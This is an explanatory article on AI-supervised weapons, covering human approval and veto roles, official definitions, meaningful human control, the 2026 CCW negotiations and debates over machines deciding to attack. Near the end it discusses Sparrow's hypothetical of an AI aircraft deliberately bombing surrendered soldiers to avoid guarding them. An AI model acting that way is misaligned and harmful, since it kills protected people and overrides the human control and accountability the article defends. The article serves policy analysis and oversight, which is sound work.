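# AI systems that supervise weapons, and when human oversight of them works

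## What AI systems do around weapons and where people fit in

Armed forces use AI systems to watch for threats, propose targets, guide weapons and, in some cases, fire them. An AI-supervised weapon is one for which an AI system watches for threats, proposes targets, decides when to fire, or can block firing. People are still involved with these weapons, but their roles differ. Some approve every attack, some watch and can call an attack off, and some finish their part before anyone switches the weapon on.

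When someone proposes that an AI system supervise a weapon, a decision-maker such as a commander, military lawyer or minister has to say what people should still do. "Keep a human in charge" is too vague an answer, because an attack has several steps and a person may control only some of them.

### One attack, step by step

In one example, a gun guards an air base against attack drones. A radar and a camera send data to a computer, which can aim the gun.

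The first step is detection. Software can monitor the whole sky around the clock and distinguish aircraft from birds and rain. A person doing this work gets tired and cannot follow forty tracks at once, but may know things that no sensor on the base records, for example that a friendly drone is returning late with a broken radio.

The software then tries to identify the object by comparing its shape, speed and path with a description of what to look for, which specialists call a target profile. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples. A match shows only that the object fits the description. A false positive occurs when the software marks something as a lawful target and it is not one. If there is time, a person can guard against this by studying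 the camera picture, calling the control tower or waiting for a better view.

Then someone or something has to decide whether to attack this object with this weapon at this moment. Software can calculate the seconds left before impact, rank several threats and estimate where debris would land. A person can judge whether the attack is lawful and worth the consequences, and can refuse to carry it out.

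At the firing step, software can aim the weapon, choose when to fire and steer a missile after launch. A person can pull the trigger or press an abort button, but the button works only while the radio link holds and the missile can still turn away.

The last step is to assess the result of the shot. Software can compare pictures from before and after and report whether the object is gone. People, some of them on the ground, are usually needed to find out what the object really was and whether the shot hurt anyone. People are also usually needed to decide whether to keep the system running after a mistake.

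In real attacks, a crew divides these steps. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single small drone that hits a target in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone involved, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there. This automation takes over parts of several people's work, and it can change what the commander sees before deciding, even if the decision formally remains the commander's.

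### The rules that the decision must satisfy

Three rules of war apply to the decision to attack. Distinction means attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians. A gunner may fire at an armoured vehicle but not at the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. An attacker may destroy an ammunition lorry on an empty road, but may have to leave it alone if it is beside a full apartment block. Precautions are the steps attackers must take, where feasible, to check the target and reduce the harm. If a market next to a depot closes at six and the attacker loses nothing by waiting, the attacker must wait.

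These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026, but states still dispute whether to add special rules for them. The existing rules also bind people. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, records broad agreement among states that people, not machines, must apply the law.

In some settings, software can apply the rule of distinction more easily than the rules on proportionality and precautions. Over open sea, for example, speed and direction may be enough to tell an incoming missile from anything civilian. Judging proportionality requires knowing the attack's military value, which depends on the commander's plan and can't be determined from sensor data. Precautions often depend on local knowledge, such as when a market closes. A person has to supply this information, either in advance or at the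 moment of attack.

### Four jobs for the software

An AI system that only warns of possible threats leaves people to identify them and decide what to do. It can miss a threat or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm does damage only if someone acts on it.

The second job is to propose targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. Software that does this is called a decision-support system, and the best-known examples are the American Maven and the Israeli Lavender. These systems do not fire weapons, but they influence attacks because a person who works through a list of proposals seldom considers what the list leaves out.

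When the software fires the weapon, a false positive can kill someone without any person having approved the shot. How often that happens depends on what the weapon is allowed to shoot at and where, and on whether anyone has time to intervene.

Software can also block fire, for example by locking a gun while a friendly aircraft crosses its path. A wrong block can be deadly because it leaves the defenders without their gun, but it does not itself fire at a bystander. One product may do several of these jobs, and an operator may be able to switch it between them by changing a setting, so a buyer cannot tell what the software will do from the description "an AI system for air defence".

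### Three places for the person

A weapon under human approval fires only after a person agrees to that attack. Many writers call this "human in the loop". A weapon under a human veto, or "human on the loop", fires unless a person stops it in time. If the person is distracted, confused or dead, the weapon fires under a veto but not under approval.

The third place for a person is earlier, when they set the area, duration and type of target and activate the weapon. They then take no further part. Article 36 describes what follows as a sequence of sensing, analysis and force inside an "envelope" of time and space. All the human judgement goes into setting that envelope. The limits can concern the surroundings as well as the weapon. The trade outlet Verdict has reported, among other controls, a restriction to places where no civilians are present.

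An arrangement can combine these positions, as when an air-defence crew sets limits at the start of a watch and keeps a veto throughout. Armed forces also move from one position to another. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine in which systems are expected to shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

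### The official definitions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) compares the American, Red Cross and UN definitions, which are all based on selecting and engaging targets.

The US definition of autonomous weapons, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and rank objects, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. The distinction depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.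 In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text appears to remain the latest public version.

In September 2026, the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on its own characterisation of them. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the wording covers any combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair interprets this as a test of what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also draws a distinction much like the American one, between a formation that the attackers have identified themselves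 and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

### Why the labels mislead

Under the American definitions, the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. Under the UN chair's test, it would presumably be autonomous if its software could complete the attack alone, whatever the crew's instructions.

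Human approval can also become outdated before a weapon strikes. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear whether that selection covers a lone tank that the swarm finds behind a barn, or who is responsible if the swarm makes a mistake.

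Another difficulty is that the target may be chosen outside the weapon. Bondar and Mande argue that software which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. According to EJIL: Talk!, the UN wording might cover such a network, but nobody could then say in advance exactly which parts make up "the weapon", because the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next.

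The most important problem with the labels is that they don't show how much a person controls. Suppose software draws a box around a vehicle on an officer's screen. The officer has a few seconds to decide, no second source of information and more boxes waiting, and clicks "approve" knowing only that the software proposed the vehicle. Another officer activates an automatic gun for 20 minutes, over a stretch of sea closed to shipping and aircraft, against objects that fly faster than any civilian plane. This officer is "out of the loop" in the usual terms because they don't approve individual shots, but they can say beforehand what the gun might hit and have good reason to think that this doesn't include civilians.

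Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon well enough to answer for what it does. The second officer may well do better by that standard, at least if the off switch works. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, calls the standard useless without further refinement and proposes judging a system by time, geography and discernment, two of which a commander can set before the attack. American policy takes a similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgement over the use of force requires broad human involvement in how, when, where and why the weapon is used, but not manual control of it. The directive also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or ask the operator.

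Limits set beforehand also have a weakness. In a position paper, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. This is also true of the gun over the closed sea, but there the user is uncertain about which missile it will hit. If the gun ran for a week instead of 20 minutes, or covered a town instead of the sea, the user would be uncertain about which people it would hit. Prior limits therefore amount to control only while they are tight enough for someone to foresee what could come within them.

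Approval has a different weakness: the person may trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which can lead an officer to approve a false positive. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement, which can lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning and let a missile through. Approval rates alone don't reveal either tendency. An officer who accepts 99 proposals out of 100 may be careless or may have excellent software, and the only way to tell is to check whether the proposals were correct.

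### What learned systems change

The question of what people should still do is older than machine learning, and none of the weapons described here required modern AI. American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). CNAS also describes munitions that release smaller guided munitions over a group of targets that an operator has chosen. Each smaller munition then picks its own target from the group. Navies have long mounted Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-moment defence, on their ships. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s.

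Most of the older weapons were used within narrow limits. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes them in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* as largely defensive, often fixed in one place alongside their operators, and restricted to set types of target. The Harpy, which goes out to look for its target, was an exception.

Learned systems loosen those limits in two ways. First, their behaviour is harder to predict. In an older system, an engineer writes the rule, such as treating anything above a certain speed on a certain course as a threat, and another engineer can read it and work out what will trigger it. A learned system gets its rule from examples. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs match the labels, and nobody writes down what the system responds to. If the tanks in its training pictures were photographed in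 snow, it may respond to the snow as well as the tanks. Testers can try the system on many cases, but they have to infer how it will treat the next one. Further training can change its behaviour again, which is why American policy requires new tests after such changes, as the Congressional Research Service notes. States have found it hard to address this problem in an international text. The UN experts' final report left out earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which attributes the omission to changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on.

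The second change is wider use. Hand-written rules work well for identifying a missile over water but badly for identifying a lorry under trees. Software that has learned to recognise lorries, guns or people can run on a cheap drone and search on land, where civilians live and where a target profile such as "person moving" fits almost everyone.

It is uncertain how far this has gone. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025, and the drone can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy of this kind, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but not always whether a person chose the target.

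## Writing down what human control requires

An officer who sets tight limits on a gun over a closed stretch of sea may have more meaningful control than one who clicks "approve" on boxes they know nothing about. A rule based on that judgement has to state what the officer must know, decide and be able to do. Campaigners began trying to write one in 2013, military analysts and philosophers followed, and CCW member states agreed on a text in September 2026.

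### From a slogan to two conditions

The advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. In 2013 British ministers were promising that the country's weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 asked what they meant. The group itself demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its reasons were that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, doesn't really control the attack. Article 36 later specified that the person must have information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, must start the attack by a deliberate action, and must be accountable for the result.

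Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre took up the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for CNAS. They looked first at ordinary weapons, over which people often have little control. A bomber crew in the Second World War could not steer a bomb after releasing it, and many bombs landed far from their targets. A definition that ruled out weapons in accepted use for decades would be hard to defend. Under their definition, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must also be good enough to make that control effective, so part of the control lies with engineers and instructors.

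Neither version explains why knowledge, testing and training should add up to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to answer this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons, and they adapted it into two conditions for machines. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on them. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

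Suppose the gun at the air base fires without human approval, and one night an air ambulance flies low over the runway on its way to a hospital. The officer on watch has an overwhelming reason not to shoot at it. Tracking requires this reason to affect what the gun does. If the software identifies targets only by height and speed, the gun fails this condition, because it would fire at the ambulance just as it would at an attack drone. The gun would meet the condition if it recognised the helicopter's identification signal and held fire. It could also meet it with the same software if the crew switched the gun off whenever the hospital announced a flight, because the condition applies to the machine together with the people and procedures around it.

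Tracing depends on what those people knew. Suppose the programmer knew that the software ignored identification signals but had never heard of the hospital. The officer on watch knew about the hospital but not how the software chose its targets, and the base commander signed the activation order knowing neither. None of them knew enough to be held responsible for the shot. The base could fix this by teaching the officer what the software ignores and letting the officer decide whether to switch it on.

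The gun can also meet one condition and fail the other. If an officer knows about the hospital and the software but switches the gun on anyway, the officer is easy to hold responsible, but the gun still does not respond to the reason not to fire.

The account is harder to apply than this example suggests. Tracking depends partly on what a system would do in situations that have not yet occurred, which is especially hard to know for a learned system. The account also requires the reasons a system tracks to be morally relevant, but is otherwise unclear about whose reasons count when a commander's wishes conflict with the law.

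### The Red Cross position

These conditions help a reviewer see what is wrong with a weapon, but they set no limits on its use. Since 2021, the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It also wants states to limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale, and to require supervision by a person who can intervene or switch them off in time.

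The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly applies existing law. A commander who cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects cannot aim them at a military target, and the rules of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

The ban on targeting people would be new. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a rule covering weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The rule also covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The main reason is that a soldier can become protected in a moment, by surrendering or being wounded, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would not risk missing the change. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces,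 who may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. It also objects morally to machines making life-and-death decisions, and would still object if the technology improved.

The Red Cross wants weapons that attack objects to be limited to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren later that day. A tank is very unlikely to switch to civilian use after someone activates the weapon and before it strikes.

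The gun over the closed sea would pass this test, since it is likely to hit only missiles. A drone that searches a supply road for lorries would fail, even if every lorry on the road that day belonged to an army. This is a real disadvantage for armed forces, because many of the things they attack, such as bridges, warehouses and ordinary vehicles, become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location.

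### Three wordings and what they let through

The American directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so that the level can differ between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. The requirement is compatible with human control, but it concerns the decision to use force rather than a person's control over the machine.

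In Geneva, the CCW's group of experts worked for most of its last mandate with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two vocabularies. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, two subjects received particular attention in 2025: the meaning of this phrase and the definition of the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, ties the phrase to specific measures. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, and limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time or that it destroys or disables itself.

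The wordings give different results when applied to a particular weapon, such as a drone that searches 40 kilometres of front for enemy radars over six hours, with no radio link after launch. Article 36's version of meaningful human control would probably rule it out, because nobody at launch knows which radar it will hit or what will be next to it, and nobody can call it back. The American wording could allow the drone if a commander had weighed those risks beforehand. The December draft could also allow it if the limits on its use made its effects foreseeable and it disabled itself at the end of its mission, because the draft accepted self-deactivation as a substitute for an off switch.

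The December draft can be stricter than a requirement for "meaningful human control", though. Suppose a drone uses machine learning to adjust its own search parameters in flight, while a trained officer watches and can stop it at any time. Someone could reasonably call that meaningful control, but it would fail under the December draft if the changes were significant and made without human intervention.

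The American wording addresses a different problem. A technician might run an automatic gun inside a fence, with a timer and a working off switch, and never consider whether firing it is justified. The technician has a good deal of control over the gun, but nobody has exercised judgement over the use of force. A rule that required only control might allow this.

### The September text

The Geneva group had been weakening its language on human control before the final session. A draft from November 2024 would have banned the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the ban had become a statement that such judgement and control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also moved this language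 from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about autonomous weapons. He did so to separate existing obligations from those specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move made it harder to argue that the rules of war already explicitly require human control.

The last session opened on 31 August 2026 with about 30 hours of meetings left. The group works by consensus, so one state's objection can block a text. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that would have told states not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the rules of war. According to an automatic transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked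 weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned against diluting it further.

States then negotiated in private. On Friday evening the chair stopped the clock, so the report they adopted early on Saturday is officially dated 4 September, although many accounts give the 5th.

The adopted text, which is not binding, requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the chair presenting the text the following week and listing its other main parts: a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The risk measures are based on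 a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances.

The order of the words in "control and human judgement" was a late change. A participant from the South Korean peace group Peacemomo describes the dispute in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The United States led the push to put "control" first, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep "human judgement" first. Egypt objected that control means something only if judgement comes before it, and that under the new order a state might claim to comply just by fitting safety devices to the machine. At the start of the session, Human Rights Watch had asked in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for "human" to apply to both words, but in the adopted phrase it clearly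 applies only to judgement.

Ireland and Norway got an extra sentence added to the text. As OhmyNews quotes it, people must use judgement to determine which measures the rules of war require, "regardless of how control is exercised", and must "implement such measures in practice". This answers much of Egypt's objection. The technician with the fence and the timer would not comply, because somebody has to decide that those measures are enough for the particular place and target. The sentence does not define what is enough, and South Korea, for one, read the text's safety measures as examples that a state may choose from.

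Another dispute was over which weapons the text covers. A system falls outside the characterisation if people have chosen "the specific group of targets". The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that a state could describe a group by its appearance, for example people in uniform carrying weapons, and then claim that humans had chosen the targets. The chair's distinction between an identified formation and a class of targets would rule out this claim. But he drew it in the meeting, and a state could still argue that the wording permits the claim.

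The report contains no ban on weapons that target people. It also no longer refers to predictability and traceability, which were among the provisions the Red Cross had told states they must keep. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects covers some of what was removed, but it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to keep the records investigators would need after a mistake.

### What the Review Conference decided

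The report went to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 a group of 42 states declared itself ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the convention.

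Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, the conference's president suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France offered a compromise that left the agreement's legal status open. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the talks ran until 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

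The outcome was close to the European compromise. Experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations refused to accept that word. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are fair, because the conference committed states to producing something by 2028, but the states that oppose a treaty can still block one then.

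Supporters of new rules have large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records that the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second. The 2023 resolution asked for a report, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate in 2024 to a small number of opponents, above all the United States. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement that Anews quotes.

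### Why states want or resist a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing rules of war were written for people. The rules place duties on states and individuals, and a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't easily carry out those duties. Victims may then have nobody to hold responsible. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that without a common text each state will interpret the law for itself. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that rules must be in place before armed forces start using the weapons routinely.

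The United States replies that international law already governs how states fight, and prefers guidelines. Its delegate in Geneva mainly argued that the text should state existing legal rules correctly and make clear where it goes beyond them, because states have joined different treaties. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also wanted more flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

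Russia rejects new restrictions more broadly. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. He called human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

Türkiye joined the September consensus with a list of reservations, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, and it did not want its acceptance of the word "must" to suggest that those rules bind it. It does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejects any duty to share source code or training data and opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

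The two sides agree on more of the law than their speeches suggest. Nobody in Geneva defended weapons with uncontrollable effects, and the Red Cross describes its proposed bans on targeting people and on targeting objectives that are not military by nature as additions to existing law. The two sides disagree about whether general duties are enough when each state decides for itself how to meet them. Russia's position is weak here, because if every state may choose its own form of human control, outsiders cannot easily show that a state has chosen too little. The opponents of fixed limits have a better argument that such limits can do more harm in particular cases. For example, an army forbidden to send an autonomous drone after an ammunition lorry on an empty road may shell the road instead and kill more people.

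Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would probably get a stronger text, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to join.

### A checklist for a reviewer

A commander or lawyer who has to judge a weapon before 2028 will have no agreed international standard to apply. The questions below draw on the elements that recur in the theories and drafts, and also cover how long a person needs to decide, which the December draft left out. The answers depend on each other, so a weapon that leaves no time for a human decision, or that nobody can stop after launch, needs much tighter limits.

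1. What does the person who activates or approves the weapon know? Ask the officer, not the manufacturer. They should be able to describe what the weapon will attack, what it could mistake for a target in this particular place, and which facts its software ignores. For a proposed target, they should also know why the system proposed it and have some other source to check it against.

2. What limits apply, and who can change them? The order should state the types of target, the area, the duration and the maximum number of engagements. It should be possible to list the civilians and civilian objects that could come within those limits. If the list is long or nobody can draw it up, the limits are too loose. The software should not be able to widen them.

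3. How much time does the person have? Measure it with a real crew at the workload expected in combat, from the moment the information appears to the last moment at which a decision still matters. Compare this with the time the crew needs to check the target. If the check takes 40 seconds and the crew has 10, treat the weapon as one that fires without human approval, whatever its manual says.

4. How does someone stop it? Find out who can do so, how long it takes and at what point it becomes impossible. Then ask what the weapon does when the radio link fails. It should break off the attack or disable itself, and the crew should have seen it do this in a test.

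5. Who answers for the result? Write down a name before the weapon is used. That person must have the knowledge described above, the authority to refuse or cancel the attack, and enough warning to use it. If the only name available is that of a junior operator who could not have prevented the mistake, the responsibility belongs higher up, and the person who holds it should sign the order.

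## Deciding whether a machine may make the decision to attack

A weapon could satisfy every question on that checklist and still be wrong to use, if machines should not make the decision to attack at all. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) asks two questions in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines would choose targets at least as lawfully as soldiers do. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether a machine may hold the power of life and death even if it would choose targets that lawfully.

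Whether a machine may make the decision to attack depends heavily on what it attacks. For example, a ship's gun might fire without human approval but only at incoming missiles, whereas a drone might patrol the edge of a town and attack people whom its software judges to be fighters. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) examines weapons like the drone, in which no person evaluates the sensor data before the software applies force.

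### Would machines obey the rules better?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for letting machines decide to attack in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He starts from the premises that soldiers often break the rules of war out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, that engineers can build machines without these emotions, and that such machines will eventually recognise lawful targets at least as well as soldiers. He concludes that machines could obey the rules better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would die.

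The most concrete advantage is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees an unknown man approaching may shoot at once, because waiting to find out who he is could be fatal. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can move closer and fire only if the man fires first. Arkin also expects machines to combine information from more sensors and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites this as a likely factor when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

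Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging civilian property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

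These figures show that soldiers under strain behave badly, but they don't measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which we would need to know to compare soldiers with the drone. Some of the killing Arkin wants to prevent is also deliberate policy, such as ethnic cleansing or punishing a population. A machine without hatred would still carry out such a policy if its commander set it to, and unlike a soldier, it could not refuse out of horror.

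Arkin admits that large problems remain, including how to turn the law into something a machine can apply and how to tell fighters from civilians. He has also written that he is not averse to a ban if machines can't reduce civilian casualties. His argument has little bearing on the missile gun, whose main advantage is speed. The potential benefit is greatest for the patrol drone, because fear and anger do the most harm where soldiers meet civilians, but the machine's task is also hardest there.

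### The cost of refusing a better machine

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. If a machine would kill fewer civilians in some setting than real soldiers doing the same job, a ban covering that setting would lead to more civilian deaths. It would also conflict with any duty armed forces have to choose the means that harms fewer civilians. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* goes further and suggests there may be a "moral imperative" to use such machines.

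In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that machines and people should be compared separately for each combat situation, with the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that this may take decades or never happen in close fighting in dense cities.

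Heller's critics doubt that anyone can reliably compare machines with soldiers. He quotes *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), which predicts that poor data will produce brittle and biased systems. The lawyer Marta Bo adds that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that soldiers' training has the same defect, since no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. This is fair, but drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, unlike soldiers.

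A better reply accepts that civilian lives should decide the matter but questions what the machine is being compared with. A remotely piloted drone also has nobody aboard to protect, and software that recognises civilians well can warn its operator without having the power to fire. Delegation is justified only if the machine does better than a person with this help. Heller answers that if the software's recommendations are accurate, the person is likely to make things worse by rejecting some of them. That is possible, but someone would have to test it for the weapon in question.

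The anti-missile gun can meet this demand when even a well-informed person would react too slowly. The patrol drone usually has time to wait for an operator, so its supporters must show that the operator's judgement does more harm than good.

### Who answers for the machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the most influential objection to delegation in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person had done this, a court could try them for a war crime.

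Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why, and rules that nobody can be prosecuted for breaking will not restrain armies. He then rules out each candidate:

- The programmers cannot fairly answer if they warned the buyer of the system's limits, or if it has learned to behave in ways they could not predict.
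- The commander cannot fairly answer for a choice that the orders did not determine.
- The machine cannot answer, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that makes the decision to attack. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully and are not mature enough to take the blame.

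One reply is that commanders already answer for crimes by their subordinates that they unreasonably failed to prevent. In *Killer Robots: Protectors of Human Rights?*, an article in the magazine Reason, the legal scholar Duncan Hollis argues that states and their officials could answer in the same way for unleashing robots. Another law professor, Peter Margulies, wants to hold commanders responsible too. This works well against a commander who sends the patrol drone over a town knowing that it cannot recognise surrender, but less well against one who took reasonable care, because command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate and a machine cannot commit one. But a soldier's honest mistake can also leave nobody guilty of a crime, and most people do not think this rules out using soldiers.

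A state could also name someone as responsible. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that this might solve the accountability problem but be unfair to the person named. Sparrow similarly objects that blaming the commander is unfair. It is much less unfair if the person knew the risks, had the authority to refuse and accepted the responsibility beforehand.

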